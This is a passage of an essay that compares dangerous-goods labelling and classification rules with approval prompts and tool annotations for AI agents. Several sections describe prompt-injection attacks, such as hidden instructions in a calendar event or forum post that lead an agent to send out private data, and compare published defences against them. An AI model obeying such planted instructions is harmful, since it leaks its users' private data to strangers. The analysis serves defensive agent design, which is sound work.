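| A skull and crossbones | The exclamation mark must not appear |
| The corrosion symbol | The exclamation mark must not appear for skin or eye irritation |
| The health hazard symbol, because the substance can cause allergy when inhaled | The exclamation mark must not appear for skin allergy or for skin or eye irritation |
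| A flame or a skull | The gas cylinder is optional |

Little Pro (2016), in *GHS Precedence Rules for Pictogram, Signal Word and Hazard Statement*, describes the aim as communicating the most significant hazards first. But the skull symbol removes the exclamation mark even where the mark would have stood for a different hazard, such as skin irritation. This rule is acceptable only because the label also has a standard sentence for each hazard. Under Article 27, in reachonline.eu's *Principles of precedence for hazard statements*, every sentence must appear unless it plainly duplicates another. The label may leave out some advice on precautions, which Article 28 normally limits to six statements.

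*Commission Regulation (EU) No 487/2013* (2013) makes an exception for containers of up to 10 ml for research or quality control. If the contents need more than two of the most serious symbols, the skull and the health hazard symbol may take precedence over the bomb and the corrosion symbol, but only if the container comes inside outer packaging with its own full label.

### Four fixed positions

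American fire crews often see another diamond on buildings and storage tanks. NFPA 704, a standard from the National Fire Protection Association, divides it into four parts. The left part is for health, the top for flammability and the right for instability, each rated from 0 to 4, where 4 is the worst. The bottom part is for special warnings, such as a crossed-out W for substances that react dangerously with water.

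This design doesn't require a primary hazard, so it needs no precedence table and can't produce a cycle. It also shows when a hazard is absent. A 0 for flammability means someone rated the substance and found that it doesn't burn, whereas a missing label on a drum could mean the consignor forgot it.

The fixed positions are also restrictive. Poisons and acids share the health number, so a crew can't tell them apart from that number. Nobody has calibrated the scales against each other, so a 3 for health isn't known to be as dangerous as a 3 for flammability, and the crew has to decide which to deal with first.

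### Digits in order of importance

Tankers on international journeys in Europe carry an orange plate with a hazard identification number above the UN number. NCEC's *Dangerous Goods Emergency Action Code List 2025* (2025), from Britain's chemical emergency centre, explains how to read the hazard number. Most digits resemble the class numbers, with 3 for flammable liquids and gases, 6 for toxicity and 8 for corrosion. The main hazard comes first, and a doubled digit indicates a more intense hazard. An X in front means that the substance reacts dangerously with water, so crews may use water only if an expert approves.

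Acrolein (UN 1092) and acrylonitrile (UN 1093) are both flammable and toxic. Acrolein's hazard number is 663, for a highly toxic substance that is also flammable, while acrylonitrile's is 336, for a highly flammable liquid that is also toxic. The three digits show both hazards, which one comes first, and how severe that one is.

The code can show little else. The single 3 in 663 covers every flash point up to 60 °C, so it doesn't distinguish a liquid that can ignite in a freezer from one that must be warm to ignite. A third hazard may be left out. Unsymmetrical dimethylhydrazine is toxic, flammable and corrosive, but its number is also 663, because the doubled 6 takes the place an 8 would need. Some doubled digits also have special meanings, such as 22 for a refrigerated gas and 99 for a hot substance, so a reader who knows only the doubling rule will misread them.

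British tankers on domestic journeys show an action code in place of the hazard number. Acrolein's is 2WE. The 2 means the crew should use a fine water spray. The W means they should wear a liquid-tight suit, expect a violent reaction and keep the spill out of the drains, and the E means people nearby may be in danger. Acrylonitrile's code is 3WE, and the only difference is that the crew should use foam instead of water spray. Swapping the order of the two hazards hardly changes what the crew does, at least for this pair. The action code alone doesn't show that either liquid is poisonous, so the tanker also displays the hazard diamonds.

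### Methyl isocyanate in each scheme

The German materials institute BAM lists methyl isocyanate's transport labels and hazard number, and the *Chemical Datasheet* in CAMEO Chemicals, an American government database, gives its NFPA ratings. The GHS symbols in this table are inferred from the datasheet, which describes the chemical as extremely flammable, very toxic to inhale, irritating to the skin and capable of permanently damaging the eyes.

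| Scheme | Methyl isocyanate | What the reader cannot tell from it |
|---|---|---|
| Package labels | Toxic (6.1) and flammable (3) diamonds | Which hazard is primary |
| Shipping paper | UN2480, Methyl isocyanate, 6.1, (3), PG I | Which hazard is in group I |
| American tank car | POISON INHALATION HAZARD | That it burns, if the optional placard is missing |
| European hazard number | 663 | How easily it ignites |
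| NFPA 704 | Health 4, flammability 3, instability 2, W | Whether it is a poison or an acid |
| GHS | Skull, flame and corrosion symbols, with a sentence for each hazard | Which hazard comes first |

None of the four transport versions includes a warning about water, though the NFPA diamond has one for a violent or explosive reaction with it. The omission is surprising, because CAMEO Chemicals attributes the Bhopal release to a reaction that began when water contaminated the chemical. The reaction is fairly slow below 20 °C but becomes violent at higher temperatures or with acids and bases. The slow reaction below 20 °C may be why the hazard number has no X. Division 4.3 doesn't cover every violent reaction with water either, since it is for substances that give off flammable gas in water.

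The crossed-out W could also mislead a crew that took it as a ban on water. The datasheet advises crews to keep water out of the container, but to spray the outside if it is exposed to fire and to use water spray against the vapour. No symbol can convey all that, but a crew can use the UN number to find the full instructions.

### What approval prompts show

An approval prompt could have the same layers, with a short label and the full request behind it. But in March 2026, Model Context Protocol reported that no client used tool annotations to add context to its approval prompts. Clients used them mostly to decide whether to ask for approval. No client let users filter tools by annotation either. The closest feature in production was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of users had turned on.

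ChatGPT's "write" badge comes close to showing an annotation, but it conveys only one distinction. The maintainers describe a better prompt, in which an agent about to clean up old files lists the files it will delete. A user might recognise one of them as the only copy of something, which the user could not learn from the word "destructive". But the list covers only deletion, so if the same command also sent the files to an outside archive, the user would need a second line to find out.

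The maintainers think annotations are used unevenly partly because their users want different things. Developers of autonomous agents think confirmations get in the way and prefer to confine the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can do little harm. Companies want more annotations than the protocol offers.

Better labels will help little if people do not read them. Claude Code's high approval rate is weak evidence of inattention, because most of the commands were probably safe to approve. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands is stronger evidence, because approving a planted command was always a mistake. Testers also missed more of these commands late in a session, so the number of prompts may matter more than their wording.

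An experiment of the same size could test the wording by showing half of the 1,053 testers only the primary effect and the other half the full list. If the list raised the share who stopped the command from the 13.6% in Anthropic's test to 20%, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The planted command would need a harmless-looking primary effect and a dangerous second one, because otherwise both labels would give the same warning.

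### One effect or the full list

The main reason to show only one effect is that approvers have limited attention. An approver who has already seen fifty prompts may read a three-word label but skip a ten-word one. Extra warnings can also make the important one harder to find. For example, an agent that works on the open web will produce many calls whose labels include "untrusted content".

The primary effect may be the one the user already expects. The primary effect of the forced push that publishes customer addresses and drops a colleague's changes is disclosure. If the user knows that the repository is public, wants to publish the code and hasn't noticed the address file, a prompt that reads "disclosure" will seem to describe exactly what they asked for. The word "destruction" might make them stop, because the task didn't call for deleting anything. A precedence table can't solve this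 problem, because it ranks effects by how bad they are, regardless of what the user expects.

The full list also adds little reading. It can never have more than five items, because there are five effect classes, and most calls will probably have one or two. It is longer only for calls with several effects, which deserve a longer look.

A prompt that a person has to answer should therefore show every grade I or II effect, with the primary one first. Grade III effects can be shown only when the approver opens the full request, unless the call has nothing worse. This copies the labeling rule for explosives, which requires no poison label on an explosive that is only mildly poisonous.

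A badge in a list of past calls or a notification on a phone needs to show only one effect if the full label is one tap away, just as a 10 ml bottle can carry a shorter label if its outer packaging carries the full one. Any other grade I effect should still be visible, because an approver who misses it may allow something that nobody can reverse. The American placarding rule similarly keeps a hazard on the vehicle if missing it could lead to a disastrous first response.

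When the approver is a program, attention is not a constraint, so it can receive all five grades in fixed positions, as in NFPA 704, with different marks for "none" and "not checked". The designers still need the ranking for cases that the program passes to a person.

### Writing the label

The shipping paper's brackets work well in a prompt, but each effect should have its own grade, whereas the three hazards of cyclobutyl chloroformate share one. If the colleague still has a copy of the lost changes, the label for the forced push becomes "disclosure I (destruction II)". The label for the marketplace renewal becomes "outside commitment II (destruction II, untrusted content I)". This label includes the overwritten settings, which the shorter one left out, and the approver no longer needs a separate phrase to explain why the overall grade is I.

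The prompt should also name the thing at risk, since "destruction II" means little to someone who hasn't read the criteria. For the forced push, it could add "customer addresses become public; a colleague's changes are removed". Like an action code, it could also suggest what to do, such as checking whether the address file belongs in the upload. A language model could write these lines for each call, but they would need checking too. Fixed sentences with the file names filled in are safer where they fit.

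Some effects will be redundant. If outsiders can only view the files in a shared folder, the leak is the only harm. The classification can then omit the access change, just as a liquid that is toxic only because it is corrosive needs no poison label. If the outsiders can also edit the files, they can damage them, and the classification should include both effects. A public link for viewing the customer folder would therefore be classified as "disclosure I", and a link for editing it as "disclosure I (access change I)".

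## Combining hazards across several calls

A label such as "disclosure I" describes one call, but some harms arise only from several calls combined. Loads of dangerous goods have the same problem. Two accurately labelled drums can be deadly side by side if their contents react, and many modest stocks at one site can together fuel a huge fire. Regulators require goods that react with each other to be kept apart, and they add up the stocks held at a site. They also have a rule, which has always had critics, for what a vehicle must display when it carries small amounts of many different goods.

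### Goods that cannot share a vehicle

Sodium cyanide is a poison and hydrochloric acid is a corrosive. If a drum of each leaks on the same lorry, the contents can react and give off hydrogen cyanide, a deadly gas. Each drum's label is correct but doesn't mention the gas, because it forms only when the two substances mix. The American road rule, *Segregation of hazardous materials* in the Code of Federal Regulations, therefore forbids carriers to load, store or transport cyanides with acids if a mixture would generate hydrogen cyanide.

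A grid covers most other combinations of classes. An X means two classes may not share a vehicle or storage facility. An O means they may if the carrier separates them so that leaks cannot mix. A blank means no restriction applies.

The carrier also has to apply the grid to subsidiary hazards if they require stricter separation than the primary hazard. For example, substances that can catch fire on their own may not travel with corrosive liquids. Zinc dust has this as a subsidiary hazard, so it can't share a lorry with battery acid. A carrier who checked only the primary hazard could miss the ban.

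Some explosives may travel together, but the load then belongs to a more dangerous division than any package in it. Division 1.2 explosives throw out fragments, while those in Division 1.5 are very hard to set off but can explode all at once. If a container holds both, all in compatibility group D, the load must travel as Division 1.1, the most dangerous division. The likely reason is that an accident with the Division 1.2 explosives could set off the others. Grading by the worst hazard works for one drum with several hazards, but grading this load by its worst package would have put it in Division 1.2.

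### One placard for a mixed load

An American lorry carrying packages from several hazard classes may display a single DANGEROUS placard instead of one for each class. The Code of Federal Regulations' *General placarding requirements* don't allow this for goods that need a placard in any quantity, such as inhalation poisons, water-reactive substances and the more powerful explosives. If a vehicle takes on 1,000 kg or more of one category at a single loading facility, it needs that category's own placard.

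In a letter to a shipper, PHMSA considered a real truckload of 500 pounds (227 kg) of flammable liquid, the same weight of corrosives and 2,300 pounds (1,043 kg) of an oxidizer, all from one facility. The shipper could use the DANGEROUS placard but also needed an OXIDIZER placard, because the oxidizer was just over the limit.

Because the limit applies to each loading facility, the weights from different stops are not added together. A lorry could collect 900 kg of flammable liquid at each of two factories, along with a few drums of acid, and carry 1,800 kg of the liquid without a FLAMMABLE placard.

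The limit used to be 5,000 pounds (2,268 kg). When the Research and Special Programs Administration's *Improvements to Hazardous Materials Identification Systems* (1994) proposed the present figure, people who had already commented disagreed about whether to keep the placard. Supporters said that it was familiar and that a placard for every product would overburden emergency crews. They accepted that a crew could learn from it only that the vehicle held more than one class. Opponents thought this was too little to be useful. The Chemical Manufacturers Association suggested dropping the placard and showing the three worst hazards in a mixed load, ranked under the section that contains the precedence table. The regulator kept the placard because it feared that too many placards would make them all less effective.

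At least some responders still find the placard hard to interpret. The HazMat Guys, who make a podcast for hazardous materials crews, call it "elusive and often misunderstood". A crew that knows only that a load is mixed has to prepare for almost anything. The Emergency Response Guidebook's *Mixed Load/Unidentified Cargo* (2024) lists explosion from heat or shock, violent reactions with air, water or foam, and contact that can cause burns, infection or death. These hazards are a good reason to keep people away, but the list doesn't help the crew choose between water and foam.

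### Adding up the stock on a site

Quantities matter most at fixed sites, where a company may store thousands of tonnes. The European Union's law on major industrial accidents is *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), usually called Seveso III after the Italian town where a chemical plant released dioxin in 1976.

Most substances have two thresholds in tonnes, one for lower-tier duties and one for the stricter upper-tier duties. The thresholds vary enormously. Methyl isocyanate puts a site in the upper tier at 150 kilograms, while methanol does so only at 5,000 tonnes. If no single substance reaches its threshold, the operator adds up the fractions:

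q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + q₃/Q₃ + … ≥ 1

Each q is the largest quantity of a substance likely to be on the site at any one time, and each Q is the threshold for that substance. If the sum is 1 or more, the law applies. Take a site with three flammable gases:

| Gas | On site | Lower-tier threshold | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen | 2 tonnes | 5 tonnes | 0.4 |
| Acetylene | 2 tonnes | 5 tonnes | 0.4 |
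| Liquefied petroleum gas | 15 tonnes | 50 tonnes | 0.3 |
| **Sum** | | | **1.1** |

No gas reaches half of its threshold, though hydrogen and acetylene come close, but all the gases together bring the site under the law. With the upper-tier thresholds of 50, 50 and 200 tonnes, the sum is 0.155, so the site has lower-tier duties.

The operator calculates separate sums for health, physical and environmental hazards, and the law applies if any sum reaches 1. All three gases count as physical hazards. If the operator replaces the petroleum gas with 2 tonnes of a poison that poses only a health hazard and has a threshold of 5 tonnes, the physical sum falls to 0.8 and the health sum is 0.4. The law then doesn't apply, although a single total would be 1.2.

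A substance with several hazards counts toward the sum for each of them, so the operator never has to choose a primary hazard. For instance, 25 tonnes of a toxic and flammable liquid might add 0.5 to the health sum, where its threshold is 50 tonnes, and 0.005 to the physical sum, where its threshold is 5,000 tonnes.

Oddly, the scheme sets thresholds for substances that react dangerously with water but leaves their category out of every sum. A site could hold 90 tonnes each of two substances that give off flammable gas in water, where the threshold is 100 tonnes, and the law would not cover it if neither substance had another hazard that counted toward a sum.

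The operator may also ignore a stock of no more than 2% of its threshold, but only if it is stored where it couldn't start a major accident elsewhere on the site, so a small amount next to a large tank still counts. For hydrogen, the 2% limit is 100 kg.

It makes sense to add tonnes, but not packing groups. The thresholds still depend on judgement, because somebody had to decide that 5 tonnes of hydrogen should count as much as 50 tonnes of petroleum gas.

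### The lethal trifecta

Like cyanide and acid, an agent's capabilities can be more dangerous together than apart. The programmer Simon Willison calls one such combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world. A language model can't reliably tell its user's instructions from those a stranger has hidden in a web page or an email, so a stranger who controls one piece of content can get the agent to read private data and send it out.

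Model Context Protocol describes how researchers demonstrated the attack by putting malicious instructions in the description of a Google Calendar event. The agent had one tool for reading the calendar and another for running code on the user's computer, and the second tool was enough for the hidden instructions to result in a theft.

The ingredients can also arrive one at a time. Suppose a user asks an agent to find out why several customers have complained about a product:

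| Call | Grade on its own | Ingredients in the session so far |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file of complaints, with names | None | Private data |
| Open a public forum about the product | Untrusted content, I | Private data, untrusted content |
| Search the web | Depends on the search terms | All three |

Hidden instructions in a forum post may lead an agent to include a customer's name in its search terms. A careful approver who read the terms would grade that call as a disclosure. But an approver can miss a name in a long or encoded search, and one more click would then complete the attack.

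The first row shows a gap in the five effect classes. Reading a confidential file harms nobody while the contents stay with the agent, so the call has no grade or label, even though the theft depends on it. The program that runs the agent should therefore track whether private data and untrusted content have come in over the whole session, and keep this record separate from the labels on individual calls.

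The protocol's maintainers treat risk as a property of the session for the same reason. Users routinely combine tools from several suppliers, and no supplier knows what the others provide. Whether a tool for searching emails is dangerous depends on what else the agent can do. Annotations on a single tool can't capture this, although several proposals would add annotations that help to spot dangerous combinations. The maintainers suggest that once a tool has brought in untrusted content, the client could treat the session as tainted and tighten approvals from then on.

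### Meta's Rule of Two

In October 2025, Meta turned the idea into a design rule, the "Agents Rule of Two". Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it changes things or communicates with the outside.

If a task needs all three properties, the agent should work only under the supervision of a person or some other reliable check. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's third ingredient because it includes deleting a file or placing an order as well as sending a message.

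A segregation table like the one used in transport couldn't express this rule, because it checks hazards two at a time and every pair here is acceptable. An agent with private data and an outgoing mailbox can write to customers. An agent with private data and untrusted content can summarise emails. An agent with untrusted content and an outgoing channel can research a question and post the answer. Banning any of these pairs would prevent useful work, but allowing them all would also permit the combination of all three, which makes the theft possible.

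Pairs that the Rule of Two accepts can still cause harm. For example, an agent that reads strangers' web pages and can delete files may destroy something without seeing private data. The rule limits only the worst combinations, so the remaining calls still need their own grades.

The rule is also hard to follow in practice. An ordinary email assistant reads private messages, receives text from strangers and sends replies, so it has all three properties from the start. If a person has to approve every reply, approval fatigue will set in. The O in the segregation grid suggests a compromise, which is to allow all three properties in one system but keep them separated. One agent could read the public web page and send a second agent, which handles the private data, only a price or a date in a fixed format that has no room for hidden instructions.

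This works only if the designers count capabilities correctly. A tool that runs any command can read files, fetch web pages and send data out, so it alone can supply the whole trifecta. The maintainers warn that a single hidden instruction could make any agent with unrestricted command-line access leak data. They recommend network controls or a sandbox where a company needs a guarantee.

### A shared budget for risk

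*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a method closer to the Seveso sum. It assigns points to each step of an agent's work and subtracts them from a single budget of 20 for the whole job, so a risky early step leaves fewer points for later ones.

A rule-based program first looks for words such as "search" or "delete" in the tool's name and for personal data and outside addresses in the arguments. It then gives the step a base risk score of 0.5, 2, 6 or 12 points, from low to critical risk. It multiplies this score by 0.8 for a read-only step, 1.3 for a change, 1.8 for sending something over a network or 2.2 for something irreversible, and raises it for outside recipients and personal data. A language model, GPT-5-mini, also scores the step, using the earlier steps as context, and the final score combines both.

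The system estimates the cost before it allows the step:

1. It generates 200 possible outputs for the proposed action and works out the cost of each.
2. It takes the worst 5% or so and calculates a weighted average, with slightly more weight on the highest costs.
3. If the result is below the remaining budget, the step goes ahead. If it equals the budget, the step goes ahead and the job then ends.
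4. If the result is above the budget, the system rejects the action and tries another. If all the retries fail (three, for example), it stops the job with a safe reply.

The "tail" in the title is the small set of bad outcomes in the second step. If 195 of the 200 outputs cause no loss and five cause a loss of 30 points each, the plain average is 0.75, which looks harmless, but the average of the worst few is well over 10.

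Pan and colleagues compared the system with five other defences and with no defence. The agent ran on GPT-4o, and the tasks came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which hidden instructions try to divert an agent from its work:

| Method | How it works | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail-risk budget | Shared budget for all steps | 36.68% | 3.93% |
| Progent | Rules on which calls each tool may make | 37.28% | 46.51% |
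| No defence | | 43.26% | 47.51% |
| Firewalls | Filters on what enters and leaves each tool | 47.21% | 12.74% |
| GuardAgent | A second agent checks each action | 65.07% | 5.04% |
| DRIFT | Planned steps, with suspicious text isolated | 69.40% | 15.81% |
| AgentSentinel | Interception and audit of sensitive operations | 89.81% | 4.96% |

The budget has the lowest rate in both columns. The paper describes the budget's false positive rate as "substantially lower" than all the others, but Progent's is only 0.6 points higher. Progent let through nearly half of the attacks, though, so no other method did well on both measures.

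Each false positive rate in the table is exactly 100% minus the method's score for completing tasks, so it includes tasks that GPT-4o failed on its own. A false positive should be a harmless action that the defence blocked, yet the agent with no defence has a rate of 43.26%, even though it blocks nothing. The false negative rates are the shares of attacks that succeeded. The table therefore shows that the budget stopped most attacks without making the agent less useful, but it doesn't show how often the budget blocked harmless actions.

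GPT-4o is also an old model. On the same benchmark, attacks on the newer GPT-5.2 succeeded 6.78% of the time without a defence and 1.36% with the budget, so there was much less room for improvement. An agent using the method needs about 2.3 times as much computing as an undefended one.

The evidence for adding costs across steps is weaker than the evidence for the system as a whole. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, 40.35% of direct attacks on GPT-4o succeeded against the full system, and 73.25% after the researchers removed the budget. But only 55.50% succeeded against an agent with no defence, so removing the budget evidently did more than stop costs from being added up. When the system ignored how one step affects the next, 54.45% succeeded, about the same as with no defence. That supports looking at the whole sequence, but a direct test of adding costs would keep the same costs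 and compare one shared budget with a separate limit for each step.

### Matching the rule to the combination

Each transport rule suits a different kind of combination:

| Combination of calls | Transport rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| They make a new harm possible together | Segregation | A private file, a public web page and an outgoing message |
| They have many small effects of one kind | Seveso sum | Thirty small orders in one afternoon |
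| They have mild, unrelated effects, and one person approves them as a batch | Mixed-load placard | Twenty edits, two invitations and a cheap order |

Labeling a batch with a term such as "mixed changes" would be as vague as using the DANGEROUS placard. It would be acceptable only for grade III effects, and only if the prompt named any class that had passed a set limit. Every effect from the fixed order should have its own line, just as an inhalation poison always needs its own placard.

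A Seveso sum for agents would need a separate total for each effect class and thresholds in real units. The designers might allow an agent to send 100 customer names or 10 internal documents to one outside recipient before a person has to review it. An agent that had sent 40 names and 7 documents would have a total of 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1, which is over the limit of 1, although neither count had reached its own threshold. People could dispute these thresholds, as they can those for hydrogen, but anyone could check the arithmetic.

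Adding the risk scores of separate calls is misleading when the calls affect one another. Under the rules for the first part of Pan and colleagues' score, eight medium-risk edits inside a company total 20.8 points, more than the entire budget. Reading a private file and then a public web page totals about 2 points at most, although those steps supply two of the three elements of the trifecta. Adding the points doesn't capture that danger, though the language model that also scores each step may detect it. Segregation rules therefore have to be applied first, and the scores can then be added for the combinations they permit.

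Deletions can interact too. If an agent deletes a file and then its only backup, each call looks recoverable to an approver who considers it alone, because the other copy still exists. A program that rechecks the facts before each call will detect that the second deletion is irreversible, but an approver who accepted both in one batch would miss this.

Overlap between calls causes the opposite error, an overcount. If an agent sends the same 40 names to the same supplier twice, the second call discloses nothing new, but a simple total would count 80 names.

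A budget can also stop the wrong call, because it blocks whichever one comes last, which may be a harmless edit after a series of risky ones. Seveso avoids this because its duties apply to the whole site, whichever tank took the sum past 1. When the budget runs out, the approver should therefore see the calls that used most of it as well as the one that is waiting.

A total that resets with each session has the same loophole as the DANGEROUS placard's limit for each loading facility. An agent could send 90 names to a supplier on Monday and another 90 on Tuesday without reaching 100 in either session. For disclosure, it would be better to keep a running total for each recipient for as long as the recipient is likely to keep the data.

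## Who assigns the label and who checks it

If an agent emails a list of customers to a supplier and nobody labels the call as a disclosure, the running total for that supplier will omit those names. Ranking, labelling and adding up all depend on someone grading the effects correctly. In transport, the consignor grades the goods, although it also pays for the packaging and can save money by understating the danger.

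### Why the sender classifies its own goods

The consignor usually made or bought the substance, so it is well placed to know what the shipment contains. Regulators also had a practical reason to leave classification to the consignor. The U.S. Department of Transportation read some comments on the 1985 rule for inhalation poisons as calling for preclearance, in which a company would notify the government of each new material before first shipping it and the government would acknowledge the material, for instance by adding it to the list. The department said that it lacked the staff to do this with more than 30,000 chemicals in commerce, and that the system would burden shippers. It would still have had to trust shippers, because it would have relied on their data.

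This arrangement does not cover some of the most dangerous goods. In Canada, the consignor of an explosive must use the classification under the Explosives Act, and radioactive material falls under separate nuclear regulations. For an infectious substance, the consignor may use a classification from the national public health or food inspection agency.

### Proof of classification and the carrier's duty to stop

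Canada's dangerous goods rules, last amended on 1 July 2026, require the consignor to keep a proof of classification for five years from the date on the shipping document and to produce it if the minister gives reasonable notice. The proof can be a test report, a laboratory report or a document that explains how the consignor classified the goods. It must give the date and the classification and, where they apply, the technical name and the classification method.

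The consignor doesn't have to send the proof to anyone, so most proofs probably go unread. A written explanation also counts as proof, even without a test. But a consignor who guessed has to put the guess in writing, so after an accident an investigator can see where the reasoning went wrong.

The carrier provides the other check. A carrier who notices an error during transport, or has reasonable grounds to suspect one, must tell the consignor and stop moving the goods. The consignor must then verify or correct the classification immediately. The carrier doesn't reclassify the goods, so the decision stays with the consignor, who has the data.

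However, a carrier can only question a hazard if it sees some sign of it. On 11 May 1996, ValuJet Flight 592 caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. A maintenance contractor had sent boxes of old oxygen generators as cargo. These devices make oxygen through a chemical reaction that gets very hot. Many were still live, but the paperwork described them as empty oxygen canisters. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that one or more of the generators had started the fire. ValuJet had no authority to carry dangerous goods, so an accurate description should have kept the boxes off the aircraft, but the people loading them had little reason to question canisters described as empty.

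### How often declarations are wrong

The closest thing to a misdeclaration rate comes from the National Cargo Bureau, an American inspection body that examined 500 containers. Freight News' *Alarming number of containers fail dangerous goods inspection* reports that 8% contained misdeclared cargo and 55% failed overall. The article calls the inspection random, but FreightWaves reports that the bureau had offered free inspections to members of a shipping lines' safety initiative after incidents such as the 2018 Maersk Honam fire, which killed five crew members. Lines that accept free inspections may not be typical.

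Government inspections cover more cargo but count every kind of fault. *One in Ten Containers Fails Safety Check, WSC Warns* (Schuler, 2025) reports that 11.39% of inspected shipments had deficiencies in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. The figures come from the World Shipping Council, a trade association. According to ICHCA International's *WSC report reveals 11.39% deficiency rate found by government cargo inspection programmes*, the inspectors found placarding or marking faults in 4,373 units, stowage faults in 4,125 and documentation faults in 913.

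Only seven port states reported, and one had a deficiency rate of 54.97%, according to PortNews. Figures from the Dutch inspectorate, ILT, in *Resultaten IMO-inspectieprogramma's voor laadeenheden 2019* work out to 52% of 1,255 units in 2019 and 46% of 1,394 in 2022. Such wide gaps between countries probably reflect how inspectors choose containers as much as how shippers behave.

These figures don't measure wrong classification directly and probably understate it. An inspector can see a missing placard from the quayside, but may need a laboratory test to find out that a liquid belongs in packing group I instead of II.

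Misdeclaration looks more important in accident records. Nichol's (2016) *27% of Ship Incidents Stem from Misdeclared Cargo* notes that shipping lines' incident reports for 2013 and 2014 attributed 27% of cargo incidents to misdeclaration, second only to poor packaging. The figure is old, and it depends on someone having identified a cause. Allianz Commercial's *Extent of mis-declared cargo* describes a growing use of software to search cargo manifests for suspicious entries, which can be done without opening the container.

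### One chemical, several classifications

The European Union has better data on honest disagreement, because companies must report their workplace and consumer classifications to a public inventory. These classifications follow the GHS criteria rather than the transport rules, but companies likewise assign them themselves. In March 2013 the EU's chemicals agency, ECHA (2013), reported that companies had submitted differing classifications for about 25% of the some 110,000 substances in the inventory. The law requires companies that report the same substance to make every effort to agree on one entry.

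A later European Commission proposal, published by IPEX, a document exchange for the EU's parliaments, gives a higher figure. It cites a 2017 consultancy study for the claim that almost 60% of companies had multiple notified classifications for a single substance. Both figures may be right, because this one counts companies while ECHA counted substances, and a few widely traded chemicals could involve many companies.

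Some of the differences are legitimate. Two batches of the same substance can contain different impurities, as the Irish regulator HSA notes in *Notification to the C&L Inventory*. Companies may also be working from different evidence. *Fulfilling the criteria for CLP classification* (Kättström, Beronius and colleagues, 2024) explains that the regulation sets criteria but doesn't oblige anyone to produce data, so each company uses what is available. ECHA does not verify the entries, and some may be wrong, according to *Classification and Labelling Inventory (C&L)* from DGUV, Germany's statutory accident insurers.

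The inventory shows how many companies chose each classification. That helps a newcomer, though a majority can share the same poor data. For the most serious hazards, such as causing cancer, the EU may instead set a harmonised classification. ECHA's risk assessment committee gives an opinion, and the Commission decides. The active ingredients of pesticides must have a harmonised classification for every hazard class.

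### What is an untrusted hint worth?

A tool's supplier is in a similar position to the consignor. It wrote the code, and it benefits if the tool looks safe, because users then see fewer approval prompts. But the Model Context Protocol doesn't require the supplier to annotate the tool, keep proof of its classification or respond to a minister's written request.

Before the annotations became part of the protocol, reviewers questioned whether clients could trust them. According to Model Context Protocol, its co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers thought the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but asked what a client could do with a flag it knew was unreliable. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server (the supplier's program that offers the tools), even the display name.

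The compromise was to call every annotation a hint. Clients must treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and each client can set how much weight to give them. A company that runs its own servers can base approval rules on the hints, while someone who has installed a stranger's server should treat them as information at best. In practice, most clients trust any server the user has installed.

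The objection is stronger than the compromise suggests, at least for the decision whether to ask the user. Under the protocol's defaults, a client already assumes that an unmarked tool is destructive. It learns nothing new if an untrusted supplier marks a tool as destructive, and it can't rely on the marking if the supplier says the tool is not. The hint would affect the decision only for a client that ignores the defaults.

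Most clients ignore the label that marks a tool as destructive. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, traced the source code of 41 popular open-source applications and developer toolkits that can call MCP tools. In 39 of them, the label changed nothing, either because the software already requested approval for ordinary calls or because it never requested approval at all. By default, 32 of the 41 had no approval step. Some suppliers nevertheless assume that clients will request approval. The developers of one mapping tool turned off its own confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves".

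### Missing and false annotations

*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) found that 58.8% of the 2,766 tools examined had no annotations. Afsar drew 400 servers at random from those in the protocol's official registry that run on the user's own machine and are distributed through npm, a large software library. Afsar tried to start each server once, without repairs or passwords, and 195 ran. Suppliers were consistent, annotating every tool on 72 servers and none on 122. In a hand-picked set of well-known servers, only 41.5% of tools lacked annotations, so judging by popular tools understates the problem.

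False annotations are harder to count, because someone has to work out what the tool does. Yao and colleagues had two language models read the code of 366 tools, with a third to settle disagreements, and classified 269 of them as destructive. They then calculated what would happen if every client asked for approval before running a tool unless its annotations marked it as read-only or non-destructive. In 5.4% of the pairings of a destructive tool with a client, the call would still run unapproved, because the tool was marked this way and had no confirmation step of its own. Adding destructive tools that the initial search had missed raised the figure to at least 10.6%.

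Some of those suppliers may have been right. Two people checked a sample of the models' labels, and whenever they disagreed with the models about whether a tool was destructive, the models had labelled as destructive something the people considered reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project. In the calculation, more caution would reduce unapproved pairings in ordinary applications from 60.7% to 5.4%, but for tools that looked risky but were harmless, it would raise the share of cases in which the user has to answer a prompt from 32.5% to 82.6%.

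Written descriptions can be wrong too. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, used a language model to compare the descriptions of 19,200 tools with their code. The model flagged 1,907 mismatches (9.93%) across 35% of the servers. On a manually validated set of 400 real tools, 96% of the mismatches it flagged were genuine. Most mismatches were about what the tool could do, and the most common fault was describing a feature that didn't exist. About a quarter were mainly undeclared side effects, or roughly 2.5% of all the tools.

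Some of the examples would fool an approver. According to its description, one tool required the user to approve each order on a currency exchange, but its code placed the order immediately. Another was described as converting a "local" PDF file, but it uploaded the file to an outside company. A client that trusted the second description would grade the call as involving no disclosure, and the call's arguments would not reveal the error.

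### AgentTrust, a label from a third party

Alternatively, someone other than the supplier can classify each call as the agent makes it. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a program that sits between the agent and its tools and returns one of four verdicts: allow, warn, block or review. It first decodes disguised commands, then compares them with 170 rules, such as one that blocks commands that delete whole folders without confirmation. This takes about two milliseconds.

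An optional language model gives a second opinion. Its instructions ask it to rate five dimensions:

- data exposure;
- system impact;
- credential risk (passwords and access keys);
- scope creep;
- reversibility.

Data exposure is close to the disclosure class used here, but reversibility measures severity. None of the five corresponds to placing an order in the user's name. The model also has to give one overall risk level and a verdict.

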